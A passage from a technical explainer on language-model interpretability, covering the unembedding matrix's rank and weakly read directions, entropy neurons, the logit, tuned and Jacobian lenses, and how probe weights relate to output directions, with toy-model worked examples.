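In one experiment, they trained eight models with the same 4,096-wide transformer layers and about 2 billion parameters on 11 billion tokens. They factored the output matrix into two thinner ones to set its rank, D, to values from 32 to 4,096. The model with D = 4,096 reached the final loss of the model with D = 32 after 700 million tokens, about a sixteenth of the data. The average benchmark score was 42.0 at D = 32, 49.1 at 256, 50.4 at 1,024 and 50.8 at 4,096, so most of the gain came by D = 256. However, lowering D also lowers the rank of the logits, so this experiment can't separate the effect of poor gradients from that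 of the older problem of limited expressiveness.

Their other experiment was meant to separate them. They trained a model with d = 576 on an artificial language in which every sequence repeats one random symbol. The circle construction shows that the output layer can express this. The model learned the language with 1,024 symbols, but with 131,072 it did not converge properly at any learning rate they tried. This could partly be due to a shortage of examples, because they kept the amount of data fixed. By their figures, each symbol appeared in about 625 sequences with the smallest vocabulary and about five with the largest. But the shortage is probably not the whole explanation, because tied models, which could in principle copy the symbol by passing its input row through to the output, fared about the same.

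Mixtures of softmaxes would not solve the gradient problem, because the gradient still has to pass through d dimensions. Godey and Artzi also tried three fixes, including pushing W_U towards orthogonality, and all of them slowed training.

### A coordinate that no output row uses

We can add a third coordinate, c, to the four-word model and set it to zero in every output row, so that the row for "queen" becomes (3, 1, 0). Like the quotation-mark coordinate in the first section, c doesn't affect the predictions, although a probe can read it.

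This changes if c is already there before the output normalization. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and doesn't subtract the mean. Applied to (0.5, 1, c), it gives all vectors the same length, √3. A large c therefore uses up length that the other two coordinates would otherwise have:

| c | Factor on the logits | man | woman | king | queen |
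|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.55 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.47 |

The ranking of the words stays the same, but the probability is spread much more evenly among them. The third coordinate acts like a temperature setting because it multiplies all the logits by the same factor.

The circle construction assumed that h could have any length, but normalization restricts its length. A model with normalization needs another way to lower its confidence while preserving the ranking of the tokens, and it can use directions that W_U maps to zero.

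The effect of an intervention depends on whether it is made before or after the normalization. Setting c to zero in h_L, before the normalization, raises the probability of "queen" from 0.47 to 0.79, while setting it to zero in h, after the normalization, has no effect on the output. A researcher who edited only h would therefore conclude that the model doesn't use c, the opposite of what they would conclude from editing h_L.

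### Weakly read directions in trained models

A singular value decomposition of W_U gives d perpendicular directions in the hidden space. Each has a singular value σ that measures the size of the change in the logit vector when h moves one unit along that direction, so a direction with a small σ has little effect on the logits.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found that the singular values of GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix drop sharply to almost zero at about the 755th of 768. Roughly a dozen directions therefore have almost no direct effect on any logit. Each neuron in the last MLP adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, and they found that a few of these vectors were unusually long and pointed almost entirely into those directions. Weight decay penalizes long vectors, so training would probably have shrunk these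 if they did nothing.

To see how these neurons work, Stolfo and colleagues set one neuron at a time to its average activation and measured the change in loss on 25,600 tokens. They did this once with the normalization scale free to change and once with it held at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two measurements hardly differed. For six of the neurons with long vectors, holding the scale fixed removed much of the effect, in some cases leaving only a small fraction. These "entropy neurons" change how spread out the output distribution is but rarely change which token is most likely, just as c does in the toy model. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

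Later work supports this mechanism and suggests that it does more than adjust confidence. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to break hidden states into many learned features. Removing some of the features in the weakly read directions changed the output entropy much more than removing random ones, and the effect shrank when the RMSNorm scale was held fixed. Other features in the same subspace had almost no effect, so being in that subspace doesn't prove that a feature regulates confidence. In *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), disabling entropy neurons switched a model between answering from its prompt and answering from what it had memorized more often than disabling random neurons did.

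Weakly read directions have a different use in the middle layers. In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) studied Llama 2 models and called the 5 percent of directions with the smallest singular values "dark". This definition is looser, covering 256 directions in the 13-billion-parameter model. Removing the dark components from hidden states in early layers badly damaged that model's predictions, mainly because of the first token. At that position, the MLP in layer 3 (counting from 0) adds a very long and almost entirely dark vector, which later attention heads use as a place to put surplus attention. The last few layers remove this vector.

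Cancedda checked this by exchanging the filtered components between different texts instead of deleting them. The first token's state is the same in every text, so the exchange changed only the later tokens, and the sudden damage from losing the dark components disappeared. When he kept the dark directions and removed a quarter of all directions just above them after layer 12, the average loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74.

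This left open what dark components do at later tokens. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) addresses that question by relating these components to how much a model relies on its context.

The number of weakly read directions also depends on training settings. Kulkarni and colleagues used effective rank to measure how evenly the singular values of W_U are spread, and found that larger batches and stronger weight decay both raised it. They attribute the lower rank with small batches to frequent tokens, which dominate each update and push many rows in similar directions. The better of their 108 models usually had a high effective rank, but many models with a high rank did poorly.

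Earlier researchers had attributed the decline of small Pythia models late in training to low effective rank. But when Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter OLMo model with Pythia's configuration, apart from the arrangement of attention, neither its loss nor its rank deteriorated. When they used less data and smaller batches, its rank was much lower, but its loss still didn't get worse. The models with the lowest ranks did, however, degrade the most when compressed to lower precision.

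### Contexts with similar continuations

If a model gives two contexts the same next-token distribution, their final hidden states can differ only in directions perpendicular to every difference between rows of W_U. The original four-word model has no such directions, so every context with the probabilities above has h = (0.5, 1). A model that predicts well must therefore give similar final hidden states to contexts with the same continuations, at least in the directions that affect the output probabilities.

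*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) predicts that the hidden states of two contexts will align if the same set of words can follow both, even if those words have different probabilities. Only a few words ever follow a given context, and a softmax can push the probabilities of the rest toward zero only by making the differences between logits larger and larger. The part of the logits that separates possible from impossible words therefore comes to dominate, while the part that sets the exact frequencies stays limited.

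In the toy model, suppose that only "king" and "queen" can follow two contexts, with probabilities of 90 and 10 percent in the first and 50 percent each in the second. The first context requires a gender coordinate of −1.10 and the second requires 0. Both require a large royalty coordinate to exclude the common words. Raising that coordinate from 1 to 5 increases the cosine between the two states from 0.67 to 0.98. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) builds on this and derives concepts from the main components of a centred table that records which words follow which contexts.

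The extreme case is neural collapse, first described in image classifiers. Late in training, the last-layer vectors of all the images in a class converge to a single point, and the points for different classes spread out symmetrically. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) applies the idea to language models, where the conditions are much less favourable. V points at equal distances from each other need V − 1 dimensions, but a language model's hidden states have only d. The same context can also have several correct continuations, so it doesn't belong to a single class.

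Real models are unlikely to get close to this picture. Godey and Artzi found that nearly all contexts in a batch of web text occur only once, so the data rarely show which set of words can follow a long context, and the model has to infer it from similar contexts. Normalization also stops h from growing without limit, although the rows of W_U can grow instead. In the models of Kulkarni and colleagues, the final hidden states had a higher effective rank than W_U and low average cosines, so they were not concentrated in a few directions. They could still form local clusters, which these measures can't detect. A probe for the kind of word that comes next may do well simply because of such clusters.

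### Checking a model

The following procedure finds how much of a particular model's final hidden state W_U reads weakly.

1. Multiply each column of W_U by the matching normalization gain, unless the software library has already done so. If the model subtracts the mean as well, also remove each row's component along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), because the normalized state has no component there.
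2. Subtract the average row from every row.
3. Compute the singular values σ_i and directions v_i of the result, and look for a sudden drop among the smallest values.
4. Collect normalized states, before the gain, at several thousand positions, leaving out the first token of each text. Compute the variance along each v_i, and find what share of the total lies in the weakly read directions.
5. Remove those directions from the states and measure how much the output distribution changes. Do this once with the normalization scale held fixed, and once before the normalization with the scale recomputed.

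Subtracting the average row of W_U matters because that row adds the same amount to every logit, which doesn't change the softmax probabilities. Before centring, the toy model's singular values are 4.47 for royalty and 2 for gender, which suggests that royalty affects the output more than twice as strongly. After centring, both are 2, and the effective rank rises from 93 to 100 percent of its maximum.

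The baseline for the share of variance in step 4 is 5 percent, which is what the weakest 5 percent of directions would have if the variance were equal in all directions. Cancedda instead divides the length of a state's dark part by the length of the rest, which would give about 0.23 for a random direction. His average for Llama 2 13B stayed below 0.75 at every layer he examined, but that limit alone does not rule out a dark part well above chance.

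Step 5 is necessary because singular values can be misleading. Each is the square root of the summed squared logit changes over the whole vocabulary, including tokens that have almost no chance of coming next. A direction that moves each of 50,000 logits up or down by 0.05 has a singular value of 11, but it changes the odds between any two tokens by at most 11 percent. A direction that raises one token's logit by 1 and lowers another's by 1 has a singular value of only 1.4, but it changes the odds between those two tokens by a factor of 7.4.

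This may partly explain the claim in the title of *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026). The paper holds the normalization scale fixed, so its claim covers direct effects on the logits but not the rescaling that entropy neurons cause.

Some models also apply a softcap to their logits before softmax. Gemma 2, for example, replaces each logit z with 30 tanh(z/30), and its configuration file lists the 30 under `final_logit_softcapping`. The softcap preserves the order of the tokens but shrinks large differences between their logits. Logits of 25 and 20 become 20.5 and 17.5, so a gap of 5 becomes 3.

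A softcap also breaks several of the results above. Log-odds are no longer linear in h, the rank limit of d + 1 no longer holds for the log-probabilities, and the weights in the gradient no longer sum to zero. Adding the same vector to every row changes the predictions, so step 2 is only approximately valid. The linearity result and the rank limit still hold for the raw logits W_U h, so it is useful to store the logits before the cap.

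### What a probe can find that the output does not express

In principle, the complete output distribution reveals nearly everything about h. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves that the log-ratios between token probabilities are a linear transformation of h. In the toy model, the logarithm of P(queen)/P(king) is 2, which gives a gender coordinate of 1, and the logarithm of P(queen)/P(woman) is 1, which gives a royalty coordinate of 0.5. Recovering h in a real model takes d such ratios whose row differences are linearly independent. Given these ratios, any linear probe on h has an exact counterpart that uses only the output probabilities. A probe on h can find additional information only in directions orthogonal to every row difference.

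In practice, the difference is much larger. Many models run in bfloat16, a number format whose neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If a property changes the logits by 0.001, rounding can erase it from the output even though a probe recovers it easily from h. Most users also see only a few of the top probabilities, or just the generated text.

*What do your logits know?* (2026) runs the same probe on the hidden states at every layer, the top k logits for the first generated token, and the generated answer, which for a yes-or-no question contains a single bit. The smallest k is 2, and the largest is 15 times the number of layers. Comparing the results shows at which stage a property stops being recoverable.

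Normalization removes the length of the final hidden state, so a probe for that length may succeed on h_L, the state before normalization, but fail on h, the state after it. A report on a final-layer probe should specify which of the two it used.

Some methods use the part of the hidden state that has no effect on the logits. *HARP* (2025) isolates this part using the singular vectors of W_U, calls it the reasoning subspace, and looks there for signs of hallucination. Its definition requires singular values of exactly zero, but trained matrices tend to have small nonzero ones, so the result depends on the cutoff chosen. The algebra also doesn't show that this subspace is used for reasoning, since the information in it could just as well be left over from earlier layers or serve to adjust confidence.

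One can split the normalized states in the same way and train a separate ordinary probe on each part. If a property is decodable only from the weakly read part, it probably doesn't directly affect the model's choice of words, but it may directly affect the model's confidence.

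## Reading earlier layers through the unembedding matrix

A model multiplies only its final hidden state by W_U, but a researcher can apply the same matrix to the hidden state of any earlier layer. This gives every layer its own ranking of the vocabulary, which one can read without labels or a trained probe. The ranking is informative only to the extent that the earlier state uses the same coordinates as the final one. Researchers call such methods lenses. The three below differ in what they do to the hidden state h_ℓ before applying the output normalization and W_U:

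| Lens | Scores for layer ℓ | Fitting data | What the fit tries to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens (2020) | W_U norm(h_ℓ) | none | nothing |
| Tuned lens (2023) | W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ) | about 66 million tokens | the model's own final prediction |
| Jacobian lens (2026) | W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ) | 1,000 texts of 128 tokens | nothing, because J_ℓ is an average of derivatives |

### The logit lens

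The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. Its predictions for GPT-2 approached the model's final prediction fairly steadily from layer to layer, according to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023).

This can work because the last hidden state, h_L, is h_ℓ plus what the later layers add to the residual stream. The logit lens leaves out those additions and computes h_ℓ's contribution to each final logit, up to a positive factor. The factor arises because the lens divides by the size of h_ℓ, while the model divides by the size of h_L. Unless the normalization also adds a bias, this factor changes the probabilities but not the order of the tokens. Near the end of the model, the remaining layers usually add little, so the lens comes close to the real output.

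*J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face site, applies the logit lens to Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The layers shown start at 15. In the lower ones, bland continuations such as "been" and "not" ranked near the top. "Spider" and "legs" appeared after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

The lens fails when later layers transform what is in h_ℓ instead of just passing it on. Suppose that an early layer of the four-word model stores gender in the first coordinate and royalty in the second, and that a later MLP swaps them. The early state (−0.5, 1) then becomes (1, −0.5), and the model predicts "king":

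| Token | Logit lens before the swap | Final logit |
|---|---|---|
| man | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| woman | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| king | −2.5 | 3.5 |
| queen | −0.5 | 2.5 |

Before the swap, the logit lens ranks "woman" first and "king" last, even though the early state already contains enough information for the model to predict "king".

Belrose and colleagues looked for such changes of coordinates by comparing the covariance matrices of hidden states at different layers. In Pythia 12B, the matrices were less similar the further apart the layers were, and the final layer's matrix often differed sharply from the earlier ones. Two coordinates with very large variance also appeared at layer 4.

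Later layers may also add much the same vector whatever the input. The logit lens leaves this vector out, which biases its predictions towards some tokens. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's predicted probability over many texts, and compared the lens's averages with the model's. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two distributions differed by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differed by only 0.0068 bits.

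### Does the logit lens depend on tying?

A common explanation for why the logit lens works is weight tying. In a tied model, hidden states start out as rows of W_U, and later layers might keep them in the same coordinates.

The evidence supports only the part about the starting point. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows logit-lens readings at every layer of two models. For "It was the best of times, it", the top tokens at layer 0 of Qwen3.5-2B are the input words. Using the same table for embedding and unembedding would produce this result, which suggests that the model ties the two, as the small Qwen3 models do. In Ministral-3-8B, which has separate tables, the layer 0 readings are unrelated to the input.

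By layer 4, however, most of the Qwen readings have turned into unrelated fragments, and most of the correct next words appear only in the last few of its 24 layers. Ministral, an untied model, also gives sensible readings only in its later layers. After "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", the lens ranks "city" first at layers 19 to 24 and "Paris" first at almost every layer from 25 to 34.

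The logit lens can also give poor predictions for tied models. GPT-Neo-2.7B is tied, but Belrose and colleagues could not get interpretable predictions from it before layer 21, even with a version of the lens that also runs the model's last layer. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers, so it showed what the model had just read instead of predicting the next token.

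Late layers can therefore give useful readings without tying, and tying does not ensure that early layers do. These models differ in much more than tying, so tying may still have a smaller effect. The tied and untied OLMo-1B models would allow a closer comparison, but Lopardo and colleagues measured their divergences with the tuned lens, which corrects for differences in coordinates.

### The tuned lens

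Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to correct both the changing coordinates and the missing constant. For each layer, they train a d × d matrix A_ℓ and a vector b_ℓ, together called a translator, while keeping the model's weights, including W_U, fixed. In the toy model, training would produce a translator that swaps the two coordinates, and the lens would then rank "king" first.

Training minimizes the KL divergence from the model's final next-token distribution to the lens's. Since the target is the model's own prediction rather than the actual next token, training does not reward the lens for learning facts about text that the model has missed. Each translator starts as the identity and trains for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, usually taken from the validation part of the model's pretraining data. A separate output matrix for each layer would need V × d numbers instead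 of d × d, and Belrose and colleagues found that it took longer to train and often predicted worse.

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues found that the tuned lens had lower perplexity and much less bias than the logit lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters. A translator fitted for one layer usually worked on nearby layers too. When the researchers applied translators fitted on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, the divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than with translators fitted on Vicuna itself.

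The tuned lens can predict the output well but still describe the hidden state poorly. Training leads it to use any feature of h_ℓ that correlates with the final answer, whether or not the model has computed that answer yet. If an early state encodes only that the answer is a colour, the lens can lower its loss by favouring the most common colours. It then ranks a colour first at a layer where the model may not yet have identified the object in the question.

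### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) built the Jacobian lens for this kind of unspoken intermediate step and describe it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a report from Anthropic. They measure how small changes to h_ℓ affect the last hidden state, instead of training a map to predict the output. The Jacobian is the d × d matrix of these effects. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in coordinate i of the last hidden state per unit change in coordinate j of h_ℓ.

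To compute the lens for layer ℓ:

1. Run the model on a text, and use backpropagation to compute the Jacobian from h_ℓ at a position t to the last hidden state at t and every later position t′.
2. Average these matrices over all the pairs t and t′ in the text.
3. Repeat this for 1,000 texts from a distribution similar to pretraining data, and average again to get J_ℓ.
4. To read a hidden state, multiply it by J_ℓ, then apply the output normalization and W_U.

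The score also counts later positions, so a high score means the state tends to make the model produce the token now or later. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues computed the derivatives only up to the second-to-last layer because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier.

In the toy model, the Jacobian is the swap matrix, so this lens also ranks "king" first. If a later layer adds (0, 2) in every context, the final state becomes (1, 1.5) and the model predicts "queen". A tuned lens would learn the added constant as b_ℓ and also rank "queen" first. The Jacobian lens would still rank "king" first, because the derivative of a constant is zero. The Jacobian lens describes what the hidden state contributes, even when that differs from the final output.

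Averaging can also mislead. If the layers swap the coordinates in half of all contexts and leave them alone in the other half, every entry of the average Jacobian is 0.5. This matrix maps (−0.5, 1) to (0.25, 0.25), so the lens ranks "queen" first, although the correct answer is "king" in the contexts with the swap and "woman" in those without it.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens ranked these concepts highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and larger for multilingual prompts and arithmetic. On one factual question, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" only in the upper layers, and the tuned lens ranked "red" first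 from 38 percent of the model's depth onwards.

They also found that the linear part of the tuned lens was close to the identity in the first third of the model. Its advantage over the logit lens there came almost entirely from the bias b_ℓ, which adds the same shift for every input. The original recipe initializes translators at the identity, so short training could also produce this pattern.

The Jacobian lens predicted the next token less accurately than the other two through most of the model. Gurnee and colleagues see this as an advantage, because they want to read the computation and not just its result.

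### Causal tests of the Jacobian lens

Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction in the hidden space of layer ℓ that corresponds to one token. Gurnee and colleagues use pairs of these directions to swap one concept for another. They find the combination of the two directions that best fits the hidden state, swap its two coefficients, and leave the rest of the state unchanged. The model then continues the forward pass from the edited state.

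For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70 percent of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent of the time on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps using directions from the logit and tuned lenses worked substantially less often.

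To test whether the "spider" direction worked only because it partly overlaps with the direction for "8", Gurnee and colleagues also exchanged the answers directly and compared the depths at which the two edits took effect. Exchanging the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by about 17 percent of the model's depth, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer.

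Another test applied the same exchange to several questions, such as those about a country's capital, language and continent. The exchange produced the correct new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when the edit was twice as strong. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had barely detected in the original state. The lens may have had the wrong direction for those concepts, or the model may have represented them in some other form.

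A word can also rank highly without affecting the task. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, the Jacobian lens showed "Spanish" about equally often whether the model had to name the language or continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language the model named, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish.

The lens's biggest limitation is that it has only one direction per token, so "prompt injection" has to appear as two separate words, and a concept without a suitable token may not appear at all. The lens also doesn't show how the model relates the words it lists, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight". Gurnee and colleagues report that some readings made no sense to them even at depths where the lens usually works.

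Long lists can also overstate how much a hidden state contains. Gurnee and colleagues estimated that about 25 token directions are active at once. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache argue that this number may be too high because several tokens can describe the same thing. They cite a later analysis by Gurnee and colleagues that found about six coherent ideas. *J-Space* makes a related point about spelling variants, translations and words with several meanings.

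That article also ran the Jacobian lens on the Gemma spider prompt. "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first at layers 22 to 24, several layers before "spider" appeared in the logit lens. This result agrees with the results on Claude, but it comes from a single prompt, and the article did not edit the hidden state.

### Splitting token scores into shared features

Every lens scores whole tokens. "Bug" has one row in W_U whether it means an insect or a software fault, so a high score doesn't show which meaning produced it. Two translations of the same word have separate rows, so their scores don't show what the words have in common.

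He and colleagues address both problems by breaking up the rows of W_U. Sparse Readout Prism trains a sparse autoencoder on the rows themselves, not on hidden states, and writes each row as

u_v = μ + Σ_i z_(v,i) d_i + r_v

Here μ is the average row, the d_i are feature directions shared by all tokens, and the z_(v,i) are the token's coefficients, at most 256 of which are nonzero. The remainder r_v is the part the features do not reproduce. The main experiments use 32 times as many features as hidden dimensions, or 65,536 for Qwen3.5-2B.

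Training subtracts μ from every row, scales the rows to the same length, and penalizes the error in reconstructing them. An extra term penalizes errors in the logit of the model's top token on English text, because a small error in a row can cause a large error in a logit.

Let h̃ be the vector that a lens multiplies by W_U. The logit difference between tokens A and B is then

(u_A − u_B) · h̃ = Σ_i (z_(A,i) − z_(B,i)) (d_i · h̃) + (r_A − r_B) · h̃

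The average row cancels. The last term in the sum is the residual, and every other term is one feature's contribution in logits. This split is exact for any dictionary, even a random one, because the residual contains all the error. A dictionary is useful only if the residual is small and the features have recognizable meanings.

He and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a". The logit lens on Qwen3.5-2B scores "bug" 20.37 logits above "insect". The features contribute +20.43 to this difference and the residual contributes −0.06. The largest contributions come from features whose top tokens concern defects, crashes and debugging. For "The child watched a tiny crawling", "bug" leads "error" by 7.7 logits, and features for mosquitoes and bees contribute to this lead. The residual is 1.4, so the features explain less of the difference than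 in the first example.

Looking for the rows closest to u_bug − u_insect is less informative, because the nearest are mostly spelling variants such as "Bug", "bugs" and "BUG", and words like "glitch" and "flaw" come further down.

To test the features more broadly, He and colleagues used them without the residual to reconstruct 8,009 logit differences from six models. They counted a difference as covered if the reconstruction favoured the right token and its error was less than half the true difference. Coverage ranged from 71.6 percent for a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to 81.2 percent for Qwen3.5-9B. On each model, the best of six simpler methods, which used neighbouring rows, clusters or principal components, scored lower, by between 8.9 and 17.3 percentage points.

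Coverage was 23 percent for the token pairs with the closest logits and 97 percent for those with the widest gap, because the average error is about 0.7 logits whatever the size of the gap. The method is therefore least reliable when the two logits are nearly equal.

In a test of word senses, He and colleagues used a benchmark of 20 ambiguous words in labelled contexts. For each sense, they chose the eight features whose contributions to the word's score differed most from the other senses in the training contexts. They then assigned each new context to the sense with the largest total:

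| Balanced accuracy (%) | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-9B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight features per sense | 89.9 | 92.3 | 79.8 |
| Same method, shuffled training labels | 40.8 | 40.7 | 42.2 |
| All feature contributions | 94.7 | 97.0 | 89.2 |
| Simple probe on the whole state | 95.8 | 97.1 | 92.0 |

The Llama model was tested on only the 13 words that are single tokens in its vocabulary. The probe on the whole state does slightly better in every case, which one might expect because each contribution is a linear function of that state. The features also link each meaning to the output, because they show which part of the "bug" row it acts through to raise the word's score.

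The learned features vary with the random seed. When He and colleagues retrained the dictionary for Qwen3.5-2B with different seeds, a new run recovered 72 to 75 percent of the related tokens that two other runs agreed on. But the best-matching feature directions across runs had cosine similarities of only 0.31 to 0.34 at the larger dictionary size. Claims about groups of related tokens are therefore safer than claims about individual features.

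The split also doesn't show what the model does with a feature. He et al. removed individual directions from the decoded state and recalculated the logits with W_U. The drops in the logits closely followed the predicted contributions but were larger in the Qwen3.5 models, mainly because the directions overlap. They didn't rerun the layers in between, so these tests can't show whether the model used the feature earlier.

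### The fitting text can change the language

He and colleagues also found that a lens depends on the language of the text used to fit it. They fitted separate Jacobian lenses on 100 English and 100 Chinese web texts, then applied both to the same hidden states. For one Chinese question about the capital of the UK, the English lens ranked "London" first at layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, and the Chinese lens ranked 伦敦 ("London" in Chinese) first.

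Two lenses could also disagree because each was fitted on a small sample. To measure this, He and colleagues fitted two lenses per language on Ministral-3-8B, using separate sets of texts. The table shows how often the top tokens differed across 80 prompts:

| Lenses compared | Layer 22 | Layer 26 | Layer 28 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Chinese, first pair | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
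| English and Chinese, second pair | 100% | 85% | 70% | 65% |
| Two English lenses | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Two Chinese lenses | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |

Sampling explains little of the disagreement between languages. On Qwen3.5-9B, the English and Chinese lenses disagreed on 51 to 80 percent of prompts, and using 300 texts per lens made little difference. He et al. report no same-language refits for that model. English and German lenses also disagreed, on 27 to 87 percent of prompts, so the effect doesn't require different scripts.

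The top token also depends on the type of lens. With the same English texts, the Jacobian lens and a regression-based lens related to the tuned lens had different top tokens on 49 to 92 percent of the Qwen prompts.

These percentages count only changes in the top token. If "London" and 伦敦 have almost equal scores, a slight preference for one language is enough to change which one ranks first. Sparse Readout Prism can show what the two readings share. In the London example, the same feature contributed most to both top tokens. This happened in 44 percent of all disagreements between the English and Chinese lenses on Qwen and about 60 percent on Ministral.

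For lenses fitted on different languages, the feature contributions behind the two top tokens had an average cosine of about 0.70, compared with 0.98 to 0.99 for same-language refits and less than 0.10 for different concepts. So the lenses often pick up related content but map it to different top tokens. The cosine is lower than for same-language refits, so the fitting text also changes the feature contributions, not just the top token.

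This bears on an older dispute about whether multilingual models work internally in English. Researchers have inferred that they do because English words appear when earlier layers are read as the model processes non-English text. In an example from Gurnee and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 had to name the opposite of "small" in Chinese. The Jacobian lens showed "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers, alongside the Chinese answer. Swapping these two directions for those of "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long".

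The edit is good evidence that the model uses these directions, but weaker evidence that they are specific to English. The "big" direction may contain a component that the Chinese word shares, and that component alone could change the answer. A lens fitted on Chinese text might label nearly the same direction with the Chinese word. Gurnee and colleagues varied the fitting data and found no meaningful improvement, but two lenses can recover concepts equally well and still have top tokens in different languages.

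One could test this by fitting the lens in both languages and separating what the two directions share from what is specific to each. If only the English-specific part changed the answer, the case for English would be much stronger. The current evidence better supports a representation that both languages share.

### Choosing and checking a lens

1. Run the logit lens on every layer first. It needs no fitting, and it shows where readings start to resemble the output. In a model that may be tied, check whether early readings only repeat the input.
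2. Choose a fitted lens to suit the question. The tuned lens is better for how well a layer predicts the final output, and the Jacobian lens is better for intermediate concepts.
3. Choose the tokens to look for before reading the results, including translations and spelling variants. Count how often they also appear for similar prompts that don't involve the concept.
4. Fit the lens at least twice on separate samples of the same kind of text, then once on text that differs in the property under study. For a claim about language, that means another language. For a claim that a model recognizes safety tests, it could mean text with fewer mentions of testing.
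5. If the top token changes with the fitting text, compare the scores of both tokens under both lenses. Sparse Readout Prism can then show whether the same features support them.
6. Exchange or remove the relevant direction in the hidden state and run the remaining layers. Repeat this with unrelated directions, scaled so that the edit has the same size. To show that a concept is an intermediate step, also edit the answer's direction and compare the depths at which the two edits work.

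He et al. needed about 11 hours on one Nvidia A40 GPU to fit a Jacobian lens for Qwen3.5-9B on 100 texts. But Gurnee et al. found that even 10 texts were enough for a Jacobian lens to outperform the other two lenses on Sonnet 4.5, so a small refit can be a useful first check.

If none of the lenses gives a readable result, the information may still be in the hidden state. Kongmanee (2025) makes this point about the logit lens in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers* but does not test it. Gurnee and colleagues provide evidence for it with the Jacobian lens. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to continue passages whose lines all broke at about the same width, which requires tracking the number of characters. The model broke its lines in roughly the right place, yet almost no numbers appeared among the lens's top tokens. When they asked for the length of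 a line instead, numbers appeared at many positions and the model usually answered correctly.

The top-ranked tokens are also only a small part of a lens's output. As with the final hidden state, the full list of logit-lens scores determines nearly everything about the normalized h_ℓ. So even when the top tokens look meaningless, the full list can contain information that a linear probe could extract but people can't read.

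In early layers, the Jacobian lens's token directions lie mostly in a small subspace, and the lens discards much of the hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the first third of the model lacks content that the model could put into words, or whether their lens fails to read it.

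## Comparing a trained probe with the unembedding directions

A probe on the final hidden state may detect only the answer the model is about to give. One check is to compute the cosine between the probe's weights and a readout direction, such as the unembedding row for " True" minus the row for " False". This is always possible because both are lists of d numbers, but the result depends on the coordinates in which the model stores its hidden states, and training doesn't always determine those coordinates.

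### Probe weights and displacements

Take any invertible d × d matrix A. Replace every final hidden state h with Ah and every output row u with A⁻ᵀu, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse. Every logit stays the same:

(A⁻ᵀu) · (Ah) = u · h

A probe takes a dot product with h, just as an output row does, so when h becomes Ah, the probe's weights w must become A⁻ᵀw to give the same scores. A displacement v is a shift in the hidden state, such as the average state for true statements minus the average for false ones. It has as many entries as w, but it becomes Av.

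In the four-word model, let A = diag(2, 1), which doubles the first coordinate of h and halves the first coordinate of every row. The hidden state (0.5, 1) becomes (1, 1):

| Token | Old row | New row | Logit with either |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | (1, −1) | (0.5, −1) | −0.5 |
| woman | (1, 1) | (0.5, 1) | 1.5 |
| king | (3, −1) | (1.5, −1) | 0.5 |
| queen | (3, 1) | (1.5, 1) | 2.5 |

The cosine between "king" and "woman" falls from 0.45 to −0.12. Both versions still make identical predictions for every text, so no test of the outputs could show which cosine is right.

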